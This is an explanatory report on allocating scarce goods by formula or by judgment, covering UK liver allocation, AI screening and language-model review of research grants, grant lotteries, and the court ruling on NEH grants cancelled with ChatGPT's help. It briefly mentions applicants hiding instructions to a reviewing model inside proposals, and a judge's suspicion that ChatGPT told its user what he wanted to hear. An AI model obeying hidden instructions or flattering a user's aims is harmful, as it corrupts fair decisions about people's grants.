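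The scheme already puts some of these patients on a separate list of "variant syndromes", which covers certain conditions that UKELD describes badly, including that patient's itch. A computer sends livers to that list at random, about one time in ten. Of 4,910 livers that reached this stage, 491 went to the variant list and 4,419 to patients ranked by the score. A committee chose the 10% share and can raise it if these patients wait too long, but nobody had to decide how many nights of sleep equal a year of life. A quota is cruder than that kind of exchange rate, but it is easier to explain and to argue about.

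### Is there a right exchange rate?

The best-known value pluralist is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in the 1950s that no formula settles every conflict between values such as liberty and equality. Someone who agrees with Berlin can still condemn some policies outright, such as selling livers to the highest bidder, while believing that urgency and fairness to the young are separate values that can't be measured in a common unit.

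Philosophers disagree about what follows when two values lack a common unit. People can still rank particular options sensibly. Kindness and punctuality have no common unit, for example, but we can tell that saving a drowning child is better than arriving on time. Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that sometimes neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either.

People usually argue for this by imagining a slight improvement to one option. Suppose a panel can't decide whether to help Frank, who will probably die this year, or Maya, who would get her youth back. If the two options were exactly equal, adding one week to Frank's expected gain would make helping him the better choice. Most people would still be undecided, so the options weren't equal. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks instead that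 "better" is vague, much as "bald" is, and has no sharp boundary in such cases. A sceptic could also say that the panel doesn't know which option is better.

If the trouble is ignorance, a correct exchange rate exists, and designers could in principle get closer to it. If Raz or Chang is right, no amount of research will find a rate that settles a case like this, and somebody has to choose. They could ask the public first, which is roughly what systems that learn values from many people try to do, but they would still have to choose.

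There is a good argument for using one rate consistently, even if no rate is correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one centre gives up three years of life to spare a patient one year of waiting, while another refuses to give up one year of life to spare a patient two years of waiting. If each had decided the other way, patients would have had two more years of life in total and one year less of waiting. The centres did worse than they could have on both values because they traded them at different rates. A national score prevents this by applying the same rate everywhere.

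A pluralist can answer that the cases may have differed in ways the figures leave out. Perhaps the first patient was the only parent of small children, and the rate ought to vary with such things. But then the centre should be able to say what the difference was, and if it can't, the waste is hard to defend.

### Open to inspection, slow to change

On one view, trade-offs are easier to see in a score than in a committee's decisions, and events in Britain support this. When Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient featured in the Financial Times investigation, asked the health service how her score worked, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed her how the formula treated someone of her age. The Edinburgh researchers did much the same with 1,808 patients. Nobody could have put 1,808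 test cases to the clinicians who allocated livers before 2018, so any preference for one age group would have been much harder to prove.

However, the exposure was slow and unplanned, and much of it came from outsiders. Public descriptions of the scheme focused on the 28 facts that go into the formula, but the choice that mattered most for the young was to have it predict survival only up to five years. Narayanan and colleagues argue that because the decision appeared data-driven, officials could agree on it without debating the values involved. They accept that someone has to ration livers and don't reject scoring altogether, but they want the public to choose the moral framework.

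The opposing view is that a score fixes a choice that should stay open to argument. A clinician who hears a good case for a young patient can act on it the next day. The patient group's 2015 warning was still unanswered ten years later. Adjustments agreed by the scheme's advisers went unimplemented for more than five years, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft of an official review. A fault in a central system can also affect everybody at once. In September 2019 an update to the kidney scheme accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, and for eight days it affected which patients appeared as candidates for named offers.

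Both views are partly right. The formula made it possible to prove how young patients were being treated, but it also made that treatment slow to correct. The delay came from software, testing and the difficulty of getting agreement when every change moves some patients down the list. It isn't inherent in scoring, since changing a number in a formula takes little time once people have agreed on it.

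The review may change the basis of the scheme. PSC Support reports that the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, which could include quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. The draft also recommended a tool for calculating priority scores. By December 2025 the review was complete, and Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe were about to lead the work of putting it into practice (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Rowe had served on the working group that revised the formula and was also one of the critics who published its results for cancer patients.

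### The National Appeals Panel

The UK also has a National Appeals Panel, a committee set up in 2011 to decide whether patients who fail the standard criteria for a liver transplant may join the list anyway. The panel doesn't decide who gets a particular liver, and it can't change anyone's Transplant Benefit Score. Patients it admits are subject to the same allocation rules as everyone else. Being admitted as super-urgent does bring priority, but a patient already on the ordinary list can't use the panel to challenge her place on it. Meredith found no way to appeal against her score, and her doctors had no power to override it.

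Each of the seven transplant centres has two representatives on the panel but only one vote. The chair and the centre bringing the appeal can't vote. An appeal succeeds if at least four centres support it, so a three–three split among the other six means refusal. For a super-urgent case, the centres have 12 hours to respond, and the appeal also succeeds if no more than two object. For a child, the other two centres that treat children must agree.

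The panel's guidelines leave it a lot of discretion. It may admit a patient who has a more than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life, and who either has a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without a transplant or has a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Quality of life can therefore get a patient onto the list, even though the score leaves it out.

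From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and the centres withdrew two. Most refusals concerned cancers that were likely to return or had already spread. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Five years later, 90% of those 95 were alive, compared with about 83% of patients who had an ordinary planned first transplant.

That is a good record, but it doesn't prove that the panel judges better than a formula would. Its patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, and nobody knows how the people it turned away would have done with a new liver. The panel's task is also easier than the score's in one respect, because the panel can approve nearly everyone. Adding someone to the list doesn't deny a liver to any particular person, whereas offering a liver to one patient means passing over everyone else who could have used it.

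PSC Support reports that the official review also recommended an appeals process for priority. The United States already has a similar process, in which a national board can grant exception points to patients whose scores understate their need. Such a board could consider the case of someone like Meredith while keeping the score for everyone else. But it would have to decide how many points her circumstances deserve, and any points it gave her would move her ahead of patients whose cases it had not heard.

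## Research grants: AI screening and the expert panel

Research funders, like the liver scheme, have more good candidates than they can help. Researchers have tested grant panels by giving the same applications to different experts, which nobody has done with liver doctors. The experts often disagree, so a program whose choices differ from a panel's may be doing no worse than a second panel would.

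### How a panel chooses

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding, assesses proposals. Usually, two to six academics in the field each review a proposal and score it from 1 to 6. UKRI drops proposals with a low average score. The members of a funding panel, who each read many proposals, then see the reviews and give their own scores from 0 to 10. Finally, they meet to discuss the remaining proposals and agree on a ranking, without knowing how many will be funded.

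The scores mix a prediction with a value judgment. Reviewers who agree that a project will work may still disagree about whether it is worth doing.

### How far reviewers agree

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported an experiment in which they had a new set of reviewers evaluate 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation. About a quarter of the decisions changed. The foundation had funded roughly half of the proposals, so tossing a coin would have changed about half of the decisions.

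In 2011, Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke measured how much chance affected grant decisions at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). They resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals many times to simulate panels with slightly different members. In these simulations, 9% of the proposals always won money and 61% never did. The other 29% sometimes won, and they included 59% of the proposals that the council had actually funded.

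Discussion doesn't seem to make different panels agree more. In a 2012 study, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues had two Finnish panels assess the same 65 medical proposals. Agreement between the panels was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and averaging the reviewers' scores from before the discussion gave the same figure. In simulated panels for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. The same team reported in 2018 that 43 reviewers of 25 NIH applications showed no agreement beyond chance. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so the applications may have differed little in quality.

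Thelwall and colleagues found somewhat more agreement on 2,267 British proposals from 2023. The average correlation between two scores for the same proposal was 0.24 for reviewers and 0.38 for panel members. But the panel members had read the same reviews before scoring, so their judgments were not independent.

Averaging several reviewers helps. If any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, the average scores of two separate groups of k reviewers should have a correlation of

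k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.24 and three reviewers in each group, the correlation between the two groups' average scores is 0.72 / 1.48, or 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder can fund a fifth of the proposals, the two groups would agree on about 43% of their winners. Picking at random would give 20%. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take 13 reviewers per proposal in each group. A high correlation is good here because it is between scores, whereas the correlation for the panels of language models was between errors.

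Sandström and Thelwall (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that reviewers differ systematically in how they weigh originality, feasibility and an applicant's record, so some of their disagreement is not random. Review scores also predict results to some extent. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

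### More applications, and more alike

Panels now have far more applications to read. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute, gives figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, so they grew by about a third between 2024 and 2025 alone. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute's director, James Wilsdon, said at a webinar that early data for 2026 suggest growth is accelerating (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, 2026).

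Wilsdon and his co-author Geraint Rees think AI explains a significant part of this growth, but accept that no one can yet say how much. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which leave researchers competing harder for fewer opportunities. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved.

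Proposals have also become harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of proposals for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships now fall below the quality threshold, down from about 20%. It attributes the drop to AI-assisted writing, which can improve a proposal's form without improving the science.

This makes reviewers' scores less reliable even if the reviewers are as careful as before. With a correlation of 0.24, 24% of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals that reviewers agree on, and the other 76% comes from disagreement. If AI halved the agreed variation from 24 to 12 and the disagreement stayed at 76, the correlation would fall to 12 / 88, or about 0.14.

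### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI to reduce the number of proposals its reviewers have to read. The foundation is private, but its biomedical programme selects projects much as public funders do, and funds about one proposal in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

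1. Developers train three language models, much smaller than those behind chatbots, on the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. The models learn what reviewers liked, not which projects led to good research.
2. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class corresponded to a score below 5.54 out of 8.
3. If all three models choose the bottom class, the system flags the proposal for removal.
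4. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees look at it briefly. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

The figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in Nature.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
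| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025, people overruled the models on 38% of the flagged proposals, and the foundation avoided full reviews of 11% of all applications. Of the 638 proposals that went to reviewers, 34 won grants.

The best evidence on wrongful rejections comes from the 2022 trial, when the foundation ran the screening alongside its normal process and removed no proposals. Human checkers chose to keep 30 of the proposals that the models flagged, but none of these reached the final interviews. The only flagged proposal that won a grant was one that both checkers had agreed to remove. The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that the models had not flagged, and the checkers would have discarded one of these, which also won a grant.

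The models still did much better than chance. The success rate was around 5%, so removing 86 of the 546 proposals at random would have eliminated about four winners. A different panel might also have turned down the winner that the screening missed.

Since 2023 the foundation has had no way to count such mistakes, because removed proposals get no peer review. This is the selective-labels problem from the bail studies. The 2023 results are indirectly reassuring, since only one of the rescued proposals reached the interviews, and it didn't win. The foundation could estimate the mistakes directly by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full review each year.

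The checkers know that the models have flagged a proposal, and some worried that this would bias them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the checkers have an incentive to agree with the models, since they then don't have to justify a decision of their own. They reply that hiding the flag would force the checkers to do a full review, and that the foundation tells the checkers that wrongly removing a proposal is much worse than reviewing one unnecessarily. They were more troubled that applicants could not appeal.

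### A keyword list beats a language model in India

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two screening methods on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A committee had sent 323 of them to expert review. One method searched for hand-picked keywords matching the programme's priorities, and the other used a language model to judge whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

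| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices that it kept | 255 of 323 (79%) | 148 of 323 (46%) |
| Committee's choices that it missed | 68 | 175 |
| Share of kept proposals that the committee had chosen | 69% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The model was 72% accurate, only slightly better than the 66% a program would have scored by rejecting every proposal. It wrongly kept slightly fewer proposals than the keyword method (96 against 115), but it kept far fewer in total, and a smaller share of those were the committee's choices. Strictness alone therefore doesn't explain why it missed proposals the committee chose. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that misses matter most at this stage, because later reviewers can reject a weak proposal but will never see one that the screening has removed.

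The result doesn't show that language models are bad at screening in general, because the model saw only the objectives and the researchers added rules that automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases. The keyword method also benefited from a list tailored to this call. But another advantage of the method was that an official could explain any rejection by pointing to the list.

### Language models as reviewers

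Scoring proposals on their merits is harder. In March 2026 Sandström and Thelwall tested several models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are available because Sweden gives the public access to official documents. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with one another's. Google's Gemma 3 27B, when it read only titles and summaries, had the highest correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.33. This was 56% of the correlation between the human reviewers.

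A model can match these experts' scores and still be wrong. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used these applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same score. A model that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

Thelwall and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2,267 recent British proposals. Gemma was again the best of six models, and its scores were averages of ten runs with varied instructions.

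| Average correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's scores | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| One panel member's scores | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma was nearly as good as an extra reviewer at predicting what a reviewer would say, but it was a poor substitute for a panel member. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores might help to find the weakest proposals or replace one of several reviewers. The models were at a disadvantage because they saw only two sections of each proposal. The researchers also used small and medium-sized models that could run on a secure system, to keep the proposals confidential, so the strongest current models might do better.

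Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, didn't need expert scores, because they planted the defects themselves. They took six British computer science proposals and devised 42 ways to damage them, such as inflating a budget or extending a project beyond the permitted period. They then compared three ways of using a language model to review the results:

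- **A single pass:** the model reads the whole proposal and the guidelines at once.
- **Section by section:** it reviews related parts separately, such as the budget together with the facilities.
- **A council of personas:** five simulated reviewers, including a "Cost Analyst" and a "Methodological Sceptic", write reviews and rank one another's, and a simulated chair combines them.

Reviewing section by section found significantly more of the defects and gave more reliable scores. The council used much more computing time and did no better than the single pass. The council's result fits the theory, since new personas add no new evidence and probably make many of the same errors. Dividing the text at least reduces how much the model has to process at a time.

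All three methods readily detected when a proposal didn't fit the call, but all largely missed unclear writing. Experienced reviewers judged most of the models' comments valid but thought they focused too much on whether the proposal followed the rules. Because the test covered only six proposals from one department, it can indicate what such models miss but not how often they miss it.

A more favourable result comes from a Stanford University programme that funds work on social problems. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a tournament in which AI agents made more than a thousand pairwise comparisons of proposals. Across more than 200 past applications, the AI ranking was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the programme eventually funded. A round cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. The test favoured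 the human reviewers, because their shortlists had helped determine which proposals could win.

Pairwise comparison might avoid a weakness of direct scoring. In an experiment with research ideas, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges could come close to the average human score without consistently telling stronger proposals from weaker ones. Gemma's scores for the British proposals also varied less than the reviewers' scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points compared with about 0.8.

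### What funders allow

In March 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, adopted one of the strictest rules on reviewers' use of AI. It forbids reviewers to delegate the evaluation (ERC, 2026). They may not use AI to summarise a proposal, judge its merit or draft a review, and they may not upload any part of it to an external system. They may use AI to polish the language of their reports or look up general information.

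Australia's NHMRC issued a similar policy in 2023. Applicants may use generative AI and remain responsible for what they submit, but reviewers must not enter any part of an application into such a tool. The Research Council of Finland has much the same rules for applicants and reviewers, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group.

These rules protect confidentiality and keep reviewers responsible for their assessments. A funder can protect confidentiality by running a model on its own computers, as the British researchers did, but that doesn't stop reviewers from delegating their assessments to the model.

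Funders disagree more about applicants' use of AI. In July 2025 the NIH made applications substantially developed by AI ineligible. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce" in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

In October 2026, UKRI began introducing eight measures to speed up its decisions, including letting its own staff reject some proposals and running a trial of AI on past applications. The trial will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions UKRI actually made. UKRI had published no results by early December.

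The AI's agreement with past decisions will be hard to interpret, because another panel would have reversed some of them. A fairer test would also give a sample of the proposals to a second human panel. If the AI agreed with the original panel as often as the second panel did, it would match human reliability, even if that is low.

CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, had already gone much further. It had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), published in September. By comparison, the "la Caixa" Foundation removed about a tenth, after two people had looked at each one. Academics protested, and CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*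 (2026).

### Repeating past taste

A model trained on past scores learns reviewers' past preferences. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that it may flag a good proposal for being too unusual. In their trial, the flagged proposal that won funding looked very different from the projects that normally succeed, and some reviewers had thought its likely impact too local.

Annual retraining can make this worse. The foundation plans to use proposals removed by the screening as examples of bad ones in later rounds, although nobody has fully reviewed them. If the models wrongly reject a certain kind of project this year, next year's training data will contain more projects of that kind labeled as bad.

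Human reviewers also penalise novelty. In a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, 142 researchers assessed 15 medical proposals and gave lower scores to the more novel ones. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a related problem in which a project on news in a small language may need a year just to gather data, while one on English can start at once. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, nobody will gather the data for the small language.

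But disagreement among people can help an applicant with an unusual idea by giving it more than one chance. If each year's panel independently has a 10% chance of funding the idea, an applicant who tries five times has a 41% chance of success (1 − 0.9⁵). A model that flags the proposal once will probably flag it again next year, so the applicant depends on the human checkers every time.

### Writing for the model

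Applicants have always tried to guess what reviewers want. This is easier when they know which model screens applications and have access to it, because they can test a hundred drafts overnight, which is impossible with a panel whose members change.

This differs from strategic voting because an applicant has no vote to misreport. She changes what the group's members judge, so rules that protect the group from dishonest members don't help. Taking the median of nine scores, for example, limits the effect of one judge who lies, but not the effect of a phrase that impresses all nine.

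A proposal may gain an advantage with AI reviewers even if the applicant didn't deliberately write it for them. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers preferred the AI-written proposal to the human-written one in all eight projects they assessed, while the human panel preferred the human-written one in five. If a funder used such reviewers, the simplest way for applicants to do well would be to have a model write the proposal. Technopolis Group says applicants could also hide instructions to the reviewing model in a document.

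How much harm fooling a model does depends on the model's role. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, an applicant who fools the screening only gets the review that most applicants get anyway. If a model ranked the finalists, fooling it could win the grant. The foundation wants to tell applicants which sections of a proposal counted against it, which is fair to honest applicants but would also help others game the models.

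Rees and Wilsdon would judge researchers less by their proposals and more by their track records, using profiles that AI helps compile. Track records are harder to fake than proposals. But they acknowledge that this could send still more money to already successful researchers and make it harder for newcomers to get started.

### Lotteries and distributed peer review

Some funders avoid part of the problem by drawing lots. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded one type of grant by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check. In a survey of its applicants published in 2020, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds.

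A lottery need not lower the quality of funded proposals much. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal, their scores correlate at 0.24, as in the British data, and the funder can fund a fifth of the proposals. If we treat what reviewers agree on as merit and assume normal distributions, we can calculate the winners' average merit in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Method | Average merit of winners |
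|---|---|
| Fund the top fifth by score | 0.98 |
| Fund the top tenth, then draw lots among the next fifth for the remaining money | 0.91 |
| Reject the lower half, then draw lots among the rest | 0.56 |
| Draw lots among everyone | 0 |

Drawing lots near the cut-off sacrifices little accuracy, because the scores there barely separate the proposals. It also gives an unconventional project in that group the same chance as any other, and once a proposal is in the draw, its wording no longer affects its chances. Bulla and Mikula favour lotteries on similar grounds, since the proposals they studied have become so alike.

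The foundation considered a lottery but decided against it. About 30% of the proposals that reach its reviewers are still immature, and interviews change the rankings considerably, so drawing lots straight after the screening would waste money on weak projects. A lottery also would not reduce the number of applications. If proposals take almost no effort to write with AI, an applicant can submit ten and have ten chances in the draw, unless the funder limits the number of proposals per person.

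Another idea is the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others don't favour. It would protect some unusual projects, but *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) argues for giving the money to the next proposals in the ranking.

Distributed peer review addresses the shortage of reviewers by requiring everyone who applies to a call to review some of the other applications, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. If each applicant reviews eight proposals, each proposal gets eight reviews. By the earlier formula, the correlation between two groups of eight reviewers would be 0.72, compared with 0.49 for groups of three, if applicants agree with one another as much as current reviewers do. UKRI calls its trials of the method promising and plans to use it more often.

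The reviewers in such a scheme are also competitors, so they have a motive to mark good rivals down. Funders can assign reviewers proposals that don't compete directly with the reviewers' own, or reward those whose scores match the consensus. Such a reward, however, would discourage reviewers from defending unusual ideas. The gain from eight reviews also depends on eight people reading the proposal. If applicants all ask the same chatbot to write their reviews, the funder may get little more than one opinion.

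## US humanities grants: ChatGPT in place of peer review, and the 2026 ruling

Research funders that use AI mostly use it to decide which applications deserve less of their reviewers' time. In April 2025, US officials instead used ChatGPT to help choose which expert-approved grants to cancel. They terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the terminations unlawful. Her 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so we know far more about this use of a language model than about most others in government.

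### How the NEH awards grants

An application goes first to a panel of experts and then to NEH staff, who make a recommendation. It then goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the agency's chair and 26 private citizens appointed by the president. The chair makes the final decision. By law, the chair can't approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, with exceptions for grants of $30,000 or less and for cases where the Council takes too long. The chair is free to disagree with the Council, but Adam Wolfson, who has served as acting chair, testified that chairs follow its recommendations more than 90% of the time.

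The NEH rarely terminates grants. Wolfson could recall only a couple of terminations from his time at the agency, about two decades, and those involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

### March and April 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

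On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent.

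Fox then used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in about 1,160 short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and start with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or NEH staff's assessments of them.

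ChatGPT linked all of these projects to DEI:

| Project | Explanation from ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Preserving recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion for a whale skeleton | It creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
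| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people after the Civil War | It explores an event that affected Black civil rights |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust | It addresses gender-based violence and "overlooked histories" |

Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings, and sent the lists to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that if a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

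Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April, from an email address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, lost a $60,000 grant four weeks before it was due to start. She says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to do the work.

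### Rationales that couldn't change the result

Asking reviewers for written reasons is useful partly because writing them can change the decision. For example, a reviewer trying to explain how a whale skeleton promotes diversity may realize that it doesn't. Fox's instructions made this unlikely because they required ChatGPT to answer yes or no before explaining. A language model produces its text in order, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer unless the version Fox used worked through the question first.

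The rationales don't seem to have changed Fox's mind either. He called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a grant he had spared because he disagreed with the answer it gave.

The letters to grantees did not include these rationales. One version gave general grounds instead: the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and the grantee had materially failed to comply with the grant's terms. Nobody had checked whether the grantees had complied. In court, the government offered further reasons, such as prioritising merit and reducing waste, but McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

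McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Language models do tend to go along with their users, but she cited no test of this. An easy test would be to ask whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI and count how many verdicts changed. ChatGPT didn't always answer yes. It did for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but it answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. The reason given was that the programme "focuses on veterans".

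### Why the terminations were unlawful

McMahon decided two lawsuits together. The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations brought one, and the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees brought the other. The case is now called *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, though her 2025 decision was published as *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. She ruled against the government on three grounds.

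The first was that DOGE had no authority to decide, because Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chair. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decision, and McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". But he had written the opposite at the time, he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't, and DOGE had overruled him. The government had also told the Supreme Court in a separate case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", which made its position here harder to defend.

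The second ground was freedom of speech. The government argued that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech, citing *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let it exclude abortion from a family-planning programme. McMahon replied that Congress had set the limit in that case. Here, Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had treated that subject matter as a reason to cancel grants. She also held that NEH grants pay for scholars' own speech, not the government's, so officials can't withdraw them because they dislike the scholars' views.

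Officials cancelled the grant for Boston Pops recordings because of the view they thought it expressed about diversity. McMahon held that, given this motive, it made no difference that the recordings don't express such a view. She also found that officials had unlawfully penalised grants for being associated with the Biden administration.

This part of the ruling leaves a new administration free to set lawful priorities for future grants. In July 2026 the NEH announced more than $40 million in new awards that reflected the administration's interest in topics such as the country's founding (Veltman, 2026, *NEH announces grants supporting projects aligned with Trump's agenda*).

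The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. A government that classifies by race or religion must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The government denied using such classifications and said it needed only a rational connection to a legitimate goal, such as reducing waste. But Fox had testified that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race". McMahon concluded that the terminations failed even the easier test, since a study of the civil rights movement doesn't become wasteful just because it concerns Black people.

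A higher court might question this last ground, because DOGE sorted projects by the people they were about, not by the race of the applicants. The first two grounds don't depend on that distinction.

ChatGPT's rationales gave poor reasons for the decisions, but they were very good evidence for the grantees. In hundreds of them, ChatGPT gave race, sex or another protected trait as the only link to DEI. If Fox had asked only for a yes or no, or a score out of ten, the grantees would have found it much harder to show how race and religion had entered the decisions.

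### Whose classifications were they?

The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon compared this to lawyers blaming AI for the invented cases in their briefs. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She held that once officials act on labels that an AI system has produced, the Constitution treats those labels as the government's own.

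This was a fairly easy case, because the officials had written the question themselves and testified that they agreed with some of the most disputed answers. A harder case would be an agency that buys a scoring system without knowing that it gives weight to race. McMahon's wording seems broad enough to make the agency responsible for the scores. But the agency might still win, because challengers generally have to prove that officials meant to discriminate when a policy doesn't openly mention race. Her ruling also doesn't bind other judges.

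The ruling also doesn't forbid agencies to use AI on grants. The Authors Guild had also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires federal agencies to make reasoned decisions. McMahon didn't decide that claim, which would have raised the question of whether a one-line prompt is an acceptable way to review a grant.

The case supports the prediction that people remain answerable for decisions they delegate to a machine, although several people tried to shift the responsibility. NEH officials told grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards. The government told the court that McDonald had made the decision and that ChatGPT had made the classifications. Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves under oath, but only because the grantees sued. McDonald has since been nominated as the NEH's permanent chair, according to the American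 Council of Learned Societies' statement on the ruling (2026).

### Have the grantees been paid?

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, notify every affected grantee, and not use the terminations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere. The law firm Feldesman calls this reinstatement in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), but the order doesn't require the NEH to pay anyone immediately. Grantees who want to enforce payment may have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

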